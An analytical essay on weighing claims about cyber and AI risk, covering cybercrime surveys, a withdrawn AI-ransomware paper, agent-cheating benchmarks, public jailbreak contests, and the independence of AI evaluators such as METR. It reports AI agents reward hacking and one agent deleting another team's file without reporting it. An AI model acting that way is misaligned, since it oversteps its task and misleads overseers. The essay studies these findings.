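Cybercrime mostly happens out of sight too, and for years companies and government agencies estimated its cost by asking people what they had lost. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why the totals were so unreliable. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people in a country with 200 million adults, and one of them reports a loss of $50,000. To get a national total, the researchers multiply each answer by the number of adults that each respondent stands for:

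$50,000 × (200,000,000 / 1,000) = $10 billion

So one person, whose story nobody has checked, adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Five such people would add $50 billion.

Exaggerated and understated losses can't cancel out, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do, which is impossible if the two groups are the same size. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 or more. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) threw out two implausible answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

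The problem is worse for rare crimes. One survey of 4,000 people found about three victims of phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% invent stories about it, half the reports are false, however large the survey. So it is not surprising that published figures for cybercrime ranged from $560 million, from a Cisco employee, to $1 trillion, from AT&T's chief security officer. The figures may have covered different things, but a reader who saw only the headline number couldn't tell.

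Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey that doesn't disclose its method. They would also discard any estimate that gives an average loss without the median or some other sign of how concentrated the losses are. In a phishing survey by Gartner, whose software rankings came up earlier, the median loss was $200 and the average $857, so a few large claims dominated the total. (Both researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells security products and also software that criminals attack, so its interests could pull either way.)

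Their criticism applies most strongly to dollar totals. Yes-or-no questions are much more reliable, because one false answer among 1,000 can change the result by only 0.1 percentage points. But the result will still be too high if victims are more likely than others to respond. If they were five times as likely, a survey of a rare crime would report nearly five times the true rate. The percentage also depends on what the survey counts as a "yes".

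### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025 a cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on ransomware written with the security company Safe Security. The paper reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, came from criminal groups that use AI. In the executive summary, this became the claim that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks.

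The paper listed groups that it had linked to AI in some way, then counted every attack by eight of them. LockBit, the most active, carried out 815. All 815 would have counted even if the only link to AI was that one member had used a chatbot to improve the grammar of one ransom note. The paper doesn't show that AI played a part in any particular share of the attacks it counted.

The denominator is even stranger, because it leaves out all but ten ransomware groups. A later table lists the ten leading "AI associated" groups, whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The headline figure covers eight of them, leaving out Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. So 80.83% is the eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten. If all ransomware groups together had made 5,000 attacks that year, the same eight would account for about 45%, and nobody would yet know how many of those attacks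 involved AI.

The paper's comparisons are weak too. It says AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022, citing a press release from SlashNext, which sold protection against phishing. The release's title gives a 1,265% increase since the launch of ChatGPT, but that figure covers all phishing emails, not only those written by AI. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread through a known flaw in Windows.

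Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, one of them as a co-founder. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk as one remedy, and cites a Safe Security blog post about how the company is transforming that field. The title page disclosed both men's jobs, but readers of the news coverage might easily have noticed only MIT's name and missed the conflict of interest. Sivesind (September 2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and called the data comprehensive.

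The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense with no proof behind them, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, said the methods made him laugh. Techzine reports that Beaumont thought the paper read more like marketing than science, and that other specialists couldn't tell how its authors had established that AI was involved. MIT withdrew the paper in November, about seven months after its date, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The paper's subtitle included "80% of Ransomware Attacks", although one defence was that the paper was a warning and was never meant to give a global percentage.

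The withdrawal doesn't mean that ransomware gangs avoid AI, and some probably used it to write messages and code even then. To find out how often, a researcher would have to examine individual attacks for traces of AI and report how many showed none. This is slow because a well-written email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and a vendor with a product to launch may not want to wait.

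### What Gray Swan's ranking can support

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which appeared on December 1, 2026, is much better evidence. Gray Swan runs the tests itself, so it doesn't depend on victims' memories or on guesses about criminals. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, among 20 models.

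Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario runs five times. With one variant per scenario, a model would get 125 runs, and a score of 0.8% would mean a single cheat. Some scenarios must have more than one variant, because other published scores, such as 1.1%, don't correspond to a whole number of cheats in 125 runs.

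Extra runs help less than they seem to, because a model that cheats once in a scenario may well cheat there every time. The number of scenarios matters more. Each of the 25 can contribute at most 4 percentage points to the average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, a gap of 3.9 points, so replacing a single scenario could in principle close it. The gap between first and last place is 62 points, which has to involve at least 16 scenarios, so no small change in the test would remove it. Readers can therefore trust that the models at the top cheated far less on these tasks than those at the bottom, but shouldn't read much into the order of models with similar scores.

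The scores also depend on how cheating is defined. Faisal describes an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and never reported it. Some people would call that carelessness rather than cheating. The UK AISI, which also tested Mythos, uses a narrower definition in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, counting behaviour as cheating only if a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It also warns that its automated monitor may miss some cases, so its rates are minimums. Readers can't compare the two organisations' percentages without allowing for these differences.

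A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions, so a company that words them differently may see a different rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, though four models cheated more. The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Under the original instructions, cheating accounted for 37.1% of successful runs but only 15.4% of all runs. Both figures are correct, but the first makes a better headline.

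Gray Swan is fairly open about the tracker. It says it publishes every result, it lets anyone reuse its charts and data, and it has a published methodology and an independence policy. But its researchers write the scenarios, and the company keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. This is a good reason, since a model trained on the scenarios would get a misleadingly low score. The secrecy also means outsiders can't judge whether the 25 scenarios resemble normal work or suit some developers' models better than others'. Gray Swan could let a few outside researchers examine the scenarios under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old ones when it replaces them.

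Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises pre-release testing to frontier labs, including scores that compare a lab's model with its competitors' models. Gray Swan therefore sells to the kind of company it ranks. Before relying on the ranking, a buyer should find out which of the ranked developers are customers, and whether any of those customers used the same or similar scenarios to improve their models. If one did, its good score may mean that its model really cheats less, or only that the model has learned to pass Gray Swan's tests.

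The tracker reports that the best model cheats in fewer than one run in 100, which a firm that wanted only to spread fear probably wouldn't announce. But the tracker also gives Gray Swan a way to advertise its own product. An update on December 2 added results on another benchmark for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models since 2024, so it appears to be grading its own product on its own test. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of the 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest. A vendor can make a persuasive sales pitch by comparing a weak model with a protected version of the same model, so an outside tester should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it to buy the product.

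People may also stretch the results beyond the tasks in the test. Cawley (2026) takes the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* from a claim about what happens when the stakes are higher. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But the tracker measures only low-stakes tasks. Testing the wider claim would require giving the same models high-stakes tasks in a realistic simulation and seeing whether their ranking stays the same.

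### Reporting a contest as 3% or 100%

Gray Swan's contests show how much two honest descriptions of one event can differ. In spring 2025, it invited the public to attack 22 models for a month, in a challenge run with the UK AISI. Gray Swan (2025) reports that attackers succeeded 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4% of the time. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by Gray Swan co-founder Zou (2025), apparently describes the same contest. Its published summary reports "100% attack success rates" and says that AI agents "completely fail" security challenges, but also gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats.

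The 100% presumably means that attackers eventually broke every agent, which was nearly certain before the contest began. They made 1.8 million attempts, an average of about 82,000 on each of the 22 models, so even a model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would have failed about eight times. We can therefore learn little from the 100% about how good the defences were.

The 100% figure still has some use, because a single successful attack could harm a bank that gives an AI agent access to customers' accounts, and a patient criminal can try thousands of times. Such a buyer needs to know the success rate per attempt, how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed, and whether a successful attack works again. Zou's summary helps with the last question: it reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

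In March 2026 Gray Swan published an article headlined "Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know." On its *Latest News* page, the company adds that no model "came out clean" after more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. That is about 21,000 attacks per model, so a clean result would have been very surprising. A careful reader can work this out from the attack count on the page, but the headline reaches far more people.

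### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

A vendor can also gain from a new law that requires people to buy what it sells. In a July 2024 Pirate Wires article, Friedman accused Dan Hendrycks of this kind of conflict of interest. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which launched publicly that week. Friedman described Gray Swan as a compliance company whose tools seemed well suited to supplying the data auditors would need.

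Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor, and didn't design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It added that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reports that he announced the same thing on X. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to follow suit.

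The accusation was fair at the time, even if Hendrycks had never thought about the money. A law that makes AI developers worry about audits can benefit a company that doesn't conduct them, because developers might buy its tests to prepare. Later managers could also have dropped Gray Swan's promise to stay out of auditing. Hendrycks would have looked better if he had sold or given up the shares before campaigning for the bill, instead of after a journalist wrote about them.

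Giving up the stake was still good evidence that Hendrycks hadn't backed the bill to make his shares more valuable, because he continued to support it without them until the governor's veto in September. Astral Codex Ten puts the AI company shares he gave away at about $20 million, though shares in a young private company are hard to value. He kept his unpaid role at Gray Swan, and presumably his friendships there, so the divestment didn't make him a neutral judge of its work.

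Pirate Wires was also connected to AI companies that stood to benefit if the bill failed, because its founder, Mike Solana, worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that had invested in them. Nobody on the side opposing the bill sold their investments in response to Hendrycks's challenge.

### What the law does about false claims

The US FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and it expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before making them. It has used this power against two companies that sold AI as protection.

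Evolv makes AI-powered scanners that detect weapons at the entrances to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons and distinguished them from harmless objects. At one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After officials made the system more sensitive, half of its alarms were false. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

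Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC said that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained to handle only academic writing. The FTC's order, made final that August, barred the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

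In both cases the FTC challenged the company's promises about its product. It didn't ask whether Evolv had exaggerated the risk of violence in schools, or Workado the spread of AI-written text. A regulator can put knives through a scanner and count how many it misses. Proving a national estimate of AI-driven crime false would be much harder, because nobody knows the true figure. If the estimate appears in a research paper instead of an advertisement, the constitutional protection of free speech would make a case even harder. Beaumont and other volunteers, who had no legal power, got the 80% figure withdrawn.

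Regulators can act against some false alarms. In 2019 Office Depot and its supplier Support.com paid $35 million to settle FTC charges over a free computer check in their shops. The check included questions about four common problems, such as running slowly. If a customer answered yes to any of them, the program reported signs of malware, whatever it found on the machine, and staff offered a repair that could cost hundreds of dollars. The FTC could prove that this warning was false because it described the state of a specific computer at the time of the check.

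When a vendor quotes an alarming industry-wide figure, a business can ask the vendor to test the business's own AI agents, put the result in writing, and repeat the test after installing the protection. The vendor may still exaggerate, but the business can hire someone else to check the result and will have a written statement to rely on in court if the result proves false.

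## Check whether an evaluator is independent

Readers who rely on an outside evaluator's verdict on a lab should ask whether the evaluator depends on that lab. They will soon have many more verdicts to read. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Companies usually call their evaluators independent, but an evaluator that takes no money from a lab may still need the lab's permission to see anything important.

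### Four tests

1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who chooses it?
3. Who controls access to the model and the data?
4. Who decides what the public gets to read?

Payment can bias a report even if the fee is fixed, because an evaluator who upsets a client may not get next year's contract. The need for access can also bias an unpaid evaluator, because a lab can refuse to let a harsh evaluator back in, and without access the evaluator would soon have no findings to publish.

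Choice matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a competent evaluator would miss the danger in a certain model 20% of the time. A lab that hires one evaluator then has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it quietly hires five, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of having a clean one to publish is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

So it helps to ask a lab how many evaluations it commissioned, as well as what the published one found.

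### Four evaluators compared

The table applies the tests to METR, Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a London group best known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them. METR's entries are based on its current statement and its 2026 reports. The other entries are based on arrangements made public by 2025, and terms like these change often.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses it | Who controls access | Who decides what is published |
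|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, and a small contract with the European AI Office; free use of models from labs, but no money | Labs, for work on their internal data; METR, for its own research | Labs, for anything that isn't public | METR writes the conclusions; a lab may be able to redact |
| Apollo Research | Grants, and some paid work for labs | Labs, for tests before a release | Labs, before a release | Often the lab, in its system card; Apollo, for its own research |
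| Epoch AI | Mostly grants and donations, with some commissions from companies | Epoch AI, for most work; the client, for commissions | Mostly public models and data; a client may own what it commissioned | Epoch AI, within any confidentiality terms |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | The British government, with the lab's agreement | Labs, before a release | AISI, which holds back sensitive details |

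All four need a lab's cooperation to test a model before its release. AISI is a government body, but it has no legal power to make a lab hand over a model. It also works for ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

METR has the strictest stated rule about money. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and turns down donations made by frontier labs' employees or at their direction. However, it uses a significant amount of free computing from the labs. AISI is one of its funders, so if the two agree about a model, their findings aren't wholly independent evidence.

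### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI shows how much trouble a hidden payment can cause. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time could solve fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath.

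On the same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when an anonymous contractor complained online that many contributors had never been told about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

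Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to a separate set of 50 problems to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the ones OpenAI had seen in full.

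In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because it had tested an earlier version on a somewhat different set of problems, probably with more computing power. But OpenAI had seen the questions, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt its score. Epoch AI would have lost very little by naming its sponsor in November 2024, and an evaluator has good reason to refuse work if the contract forbids it to say who is paying.

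### Pressure to go easy and pressure to find alarm

An evaluator that depends on a lab has reason to go easy on it. METR takes no fees but still faces some of this pressure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged in November 2026 that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

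An evaluator that depends on donors who are worried about AI is under the opposite pressure. METR says it exists partly because humanity could lose control of AI. People who share that fear are more likely to work there or donate, and many would presumably stop if the danger turned out to be small. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism.

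METR's publications show less sign of this bias than the critics might expect. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR published this result prominently, though it made AI look weaker than the developers had believed. But a donor can also influence which questions an evaluator asks. METR concentrates on loss of control, so however honest its work is, readers won't learn much from it about surveillance or discrimination.

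Evaluators' staff and funders also overlap. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found the same names recurring among the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. One METR board member was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Page Hedley, the adviser whom Amodei brought to OpenAI in 2017, now runs a third, Guidelight. Hedley once directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. These ties mean that several evaluators could share the same blind spot, though they don't show that anyone altered a finding.

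A reader can partly correct for this by looking for evaluators whose interests conflict with each other. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators and says Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses, so it has reason to want Claude to look safe. Hugging Face distributes downloadable models that compete with Claude, and one of its co-founders signed the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe. A report that found little wrong with Anthropic would therefore be more persuasive from Hugging Face than from Accenture, and the reverse is true of a damning report.

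### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about how payment affects auditors comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose the auditors and pay them directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants, left 240 under the old rules, and randomly selected the other 233 for four changes:

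- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, the auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

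Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the new system can't have worked simply by attracting more honest auditors. The trial's main weakness is that the plants got all the changes together, so it shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. A reformer who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

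### What carries over to AI

The old auditors in Gujarat did not need a contract that paid them for a clean report, because they could expect to lose work if they sent in a bad one. The rules that evaluators have proposed for themselves don't fully prevent this. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators inside a lab should not accept any reward that depends on their findings, and that a frontier lab should not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them. These are sensible rules, and Accenture would have trouble meeting the last one. But a lab could still choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee, and quietly decline to renew its contract after a bad report.

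Central payment is the easiest part of the trial to copy. Every frontier lab could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and a public body could hire the evaluators. The labs would still pay for the evaluations, but no lab could stop paying an evaluator that had criticised it.

Random assignment would be much harder. It works when plenty of auditors can do the same job, as with the fairly standard task of measuring smoke from a chimney. AI has perhaps half a dozen frontier labs and not many more organisations able to assess them, with different specialities. If only two can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random achieves little. Having so few evaluators does mean that a lab can't easily shop around for a lenient one, but it also makes a lenient one hard for the public to replace.

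Re-checking results and paying evaluators for accuracy both require a right answer to compare against. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later, and a second tester can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model, but nobody can check a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low in this way. A fund could still pay for accuracy on the parts of an evaluation that somebody can repeat, such as whether a safeguard fails under a particular attack. For the rest, it could pay a second team to examine the same confidential evidence.

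The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant or shut it down, so a plant had reason to fear an honest report. If an AI evaluator reports something alarming, in most places no official has to act on it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends another model, Germany's TÜV organisations, which grew out of 19th-century steam boiler inspections and now test cars, lifts and factories. It argues that countries should set up trusted inspectors before the first disaster. However, TÜV firms work for paying clients. In 2018 the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD certified that a mining company's dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed about 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of both companies, while TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.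 Anyone copying the TÜV model for AI would need to change who pays the inspector.

### Standards that evaluators have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote their own standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's requirements. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they should be able to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods, and how they present the results.

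A reader can use that standard as a checklist. For example, an evaluator that had four days and a fixed list of prompts did not meet it, regardless of who paid for the evaluation.

AEF-1 is weaker on personal and financial ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard makes evaluators disclose ownership by a lab's competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it doesn't require donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies. Nor can it stop a lab from using future access to pressure evaluators. That problem is the hardest to fix with a better standard, because the lab would have to give up its power to choose who gets access. Bak-Coleman regards the prediction that AI will destroy humanity as a crank claim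 and so has no sympathy with many of the forum's members, but anyone can check these objections against the standard.

Most of the other gaps would be easy to close, but doing so would have drawbacks. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a lab would also exclude many of the people who know how labs train models. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooling-off period for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. It also proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standardising contracts so that labs can't shop for a favourable auditor. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

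Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it protects them from theft, how it uses unreleased ones and how it makes decisions about safety. Their four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much they can prove. At level 1, which they describe as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, trusts the company's statements less and looks at its risks more broadly. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at levels 3 and 4.

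These levels would stop companies from using the word "audited" for very different amounts of checking. The paper also proposes an overseer that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Transluce, as well as a commercial testing company and an AI insurance firm. Several of these organisations would get more work if governments adopted the plan, although they would also have to submit to the new overseer.

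### Who owns the computers

Both proposals apply once somebody has let an evaluator in. Adan and colleagues ask what an evaluator needs before that. Their framework, PAAI, has four parts, which are power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and models the tests need.

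| | Controls the infrastructure | Doesn't control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the tests | Constrained independence: it can run its own tests, as far as its resources allow | Dependent innovation: it has the ideas but needs someone else's resources |
| Doesn't design the tests | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data or labour for other people's tests |

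They applied this to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidates. African teams often supplied data, knowledge of languages and ideas for tests, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure and the evaluation rules. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

In three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, labelled data in an early exercise. By 2025 it was designing tests of whether AI agents would help with fraud and phishing, but the published records don't show it running a model. So a report with ten governments' names on it may rest on test runs by only two or three of them.

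The main finding follows partly from the definitions. Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can keep working without approval from whoever supplies their resources, so a team that depends on a supplier could hardly have scored well. Twelve well-documented projects are also a small sample, and an absence of records doesn't prove that Kenya never ran a model. The distinction between independent and dependent evaluators is still useful, and it applies to rich evaluators too. Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. METR, for example, relies on free computing from the labs it examines. But they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. Bak-Coleman would object to this rule because it overlooks what donors want.

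### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 5, 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research raises nearly all of these problems. METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people.

Anthropic invited METR to do the new assessment even though METR had criticized an earlier risk report from the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. A company looking for a lenient evaluator would probably have picked someone else. METR took no payment for the new assessment. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.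 In Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1 fails to catch this kind of conflict.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and figures on computing, staffing and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, and a lab that advertises its caution might not want an outside opinion on it.

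METR estimated that the pace in October 2026 was double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous.

Two details suggest that METR was not simply looking for reasons to raise alarm. First, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, although "12 times faster" would have attracted more attention than "twice". Second, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial speed-up. One METR researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

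Readers can't check the central estimate, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see what kinds are missing. It also kept control of its conclusions and had the right to say when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

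Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. This did not satisfy members of the British Parliament, and on November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to the company about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, calling it highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

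The reason is plausible. A company that has found a way to speed up its research has something worth hiding, and if rivals copied it, the whole industry might move faster, which METR doesn't want either. But commercial secrecy would also hide anything embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know whether it did. A second evaluator from outside METR's circle could read the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it reached the same conclusion, without revealing any more to rivals. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to demand the full version.

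The formal terms alone would have been a poor guide to how much Anthropic would censor. The company could have vetoed all of another METR review, published on October 20 under older terms, but it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In the November assessment it could redact only information that wasn't already public, and it redacted heavily. The October reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen its research data, so there was much more to redact. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for judging evaluators by how much evidence they publish, because outsiders can then spot a weak or overly friendly evaluator. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, mostly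 because of Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

METR also compared Anthropic's private figures with its public statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

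"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but few readers would guess that the estimate was so close to two. Suppose the true figure is normally distributed around the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that it was above two would then be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough to justify such a definite statement. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

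The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the early warning level. Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, citing expected rather than observed progress. METR's criticism may have hastened that decision, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

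Anthropic's error made the danger look smaller. The August report played down the speed-up at a time when admitting it might have triggered the company's own rules. A company that wanted only to frighten people could have rounded 1.97 up to two and called it a doubling. The public learned of the difference only because an evaluator that Anthropic didn't pay had read both versions.

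## Make a credible danger claim when you stand to gain

Suppose an organisation believes that an AI system is dangerous and will also make money if the public agrees. If it keeps quiet, people may miss a warning they need. Insisting that it is sincere will persuade few people, because a dishonest organisation would do the same. But it can make its claim easy for people who distrust the organisation to check. Seven steps help, and they work best in this order, since nobody can design a test for a claim that is still vague.

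| Step | What it costs | What it proves | How people fake it |
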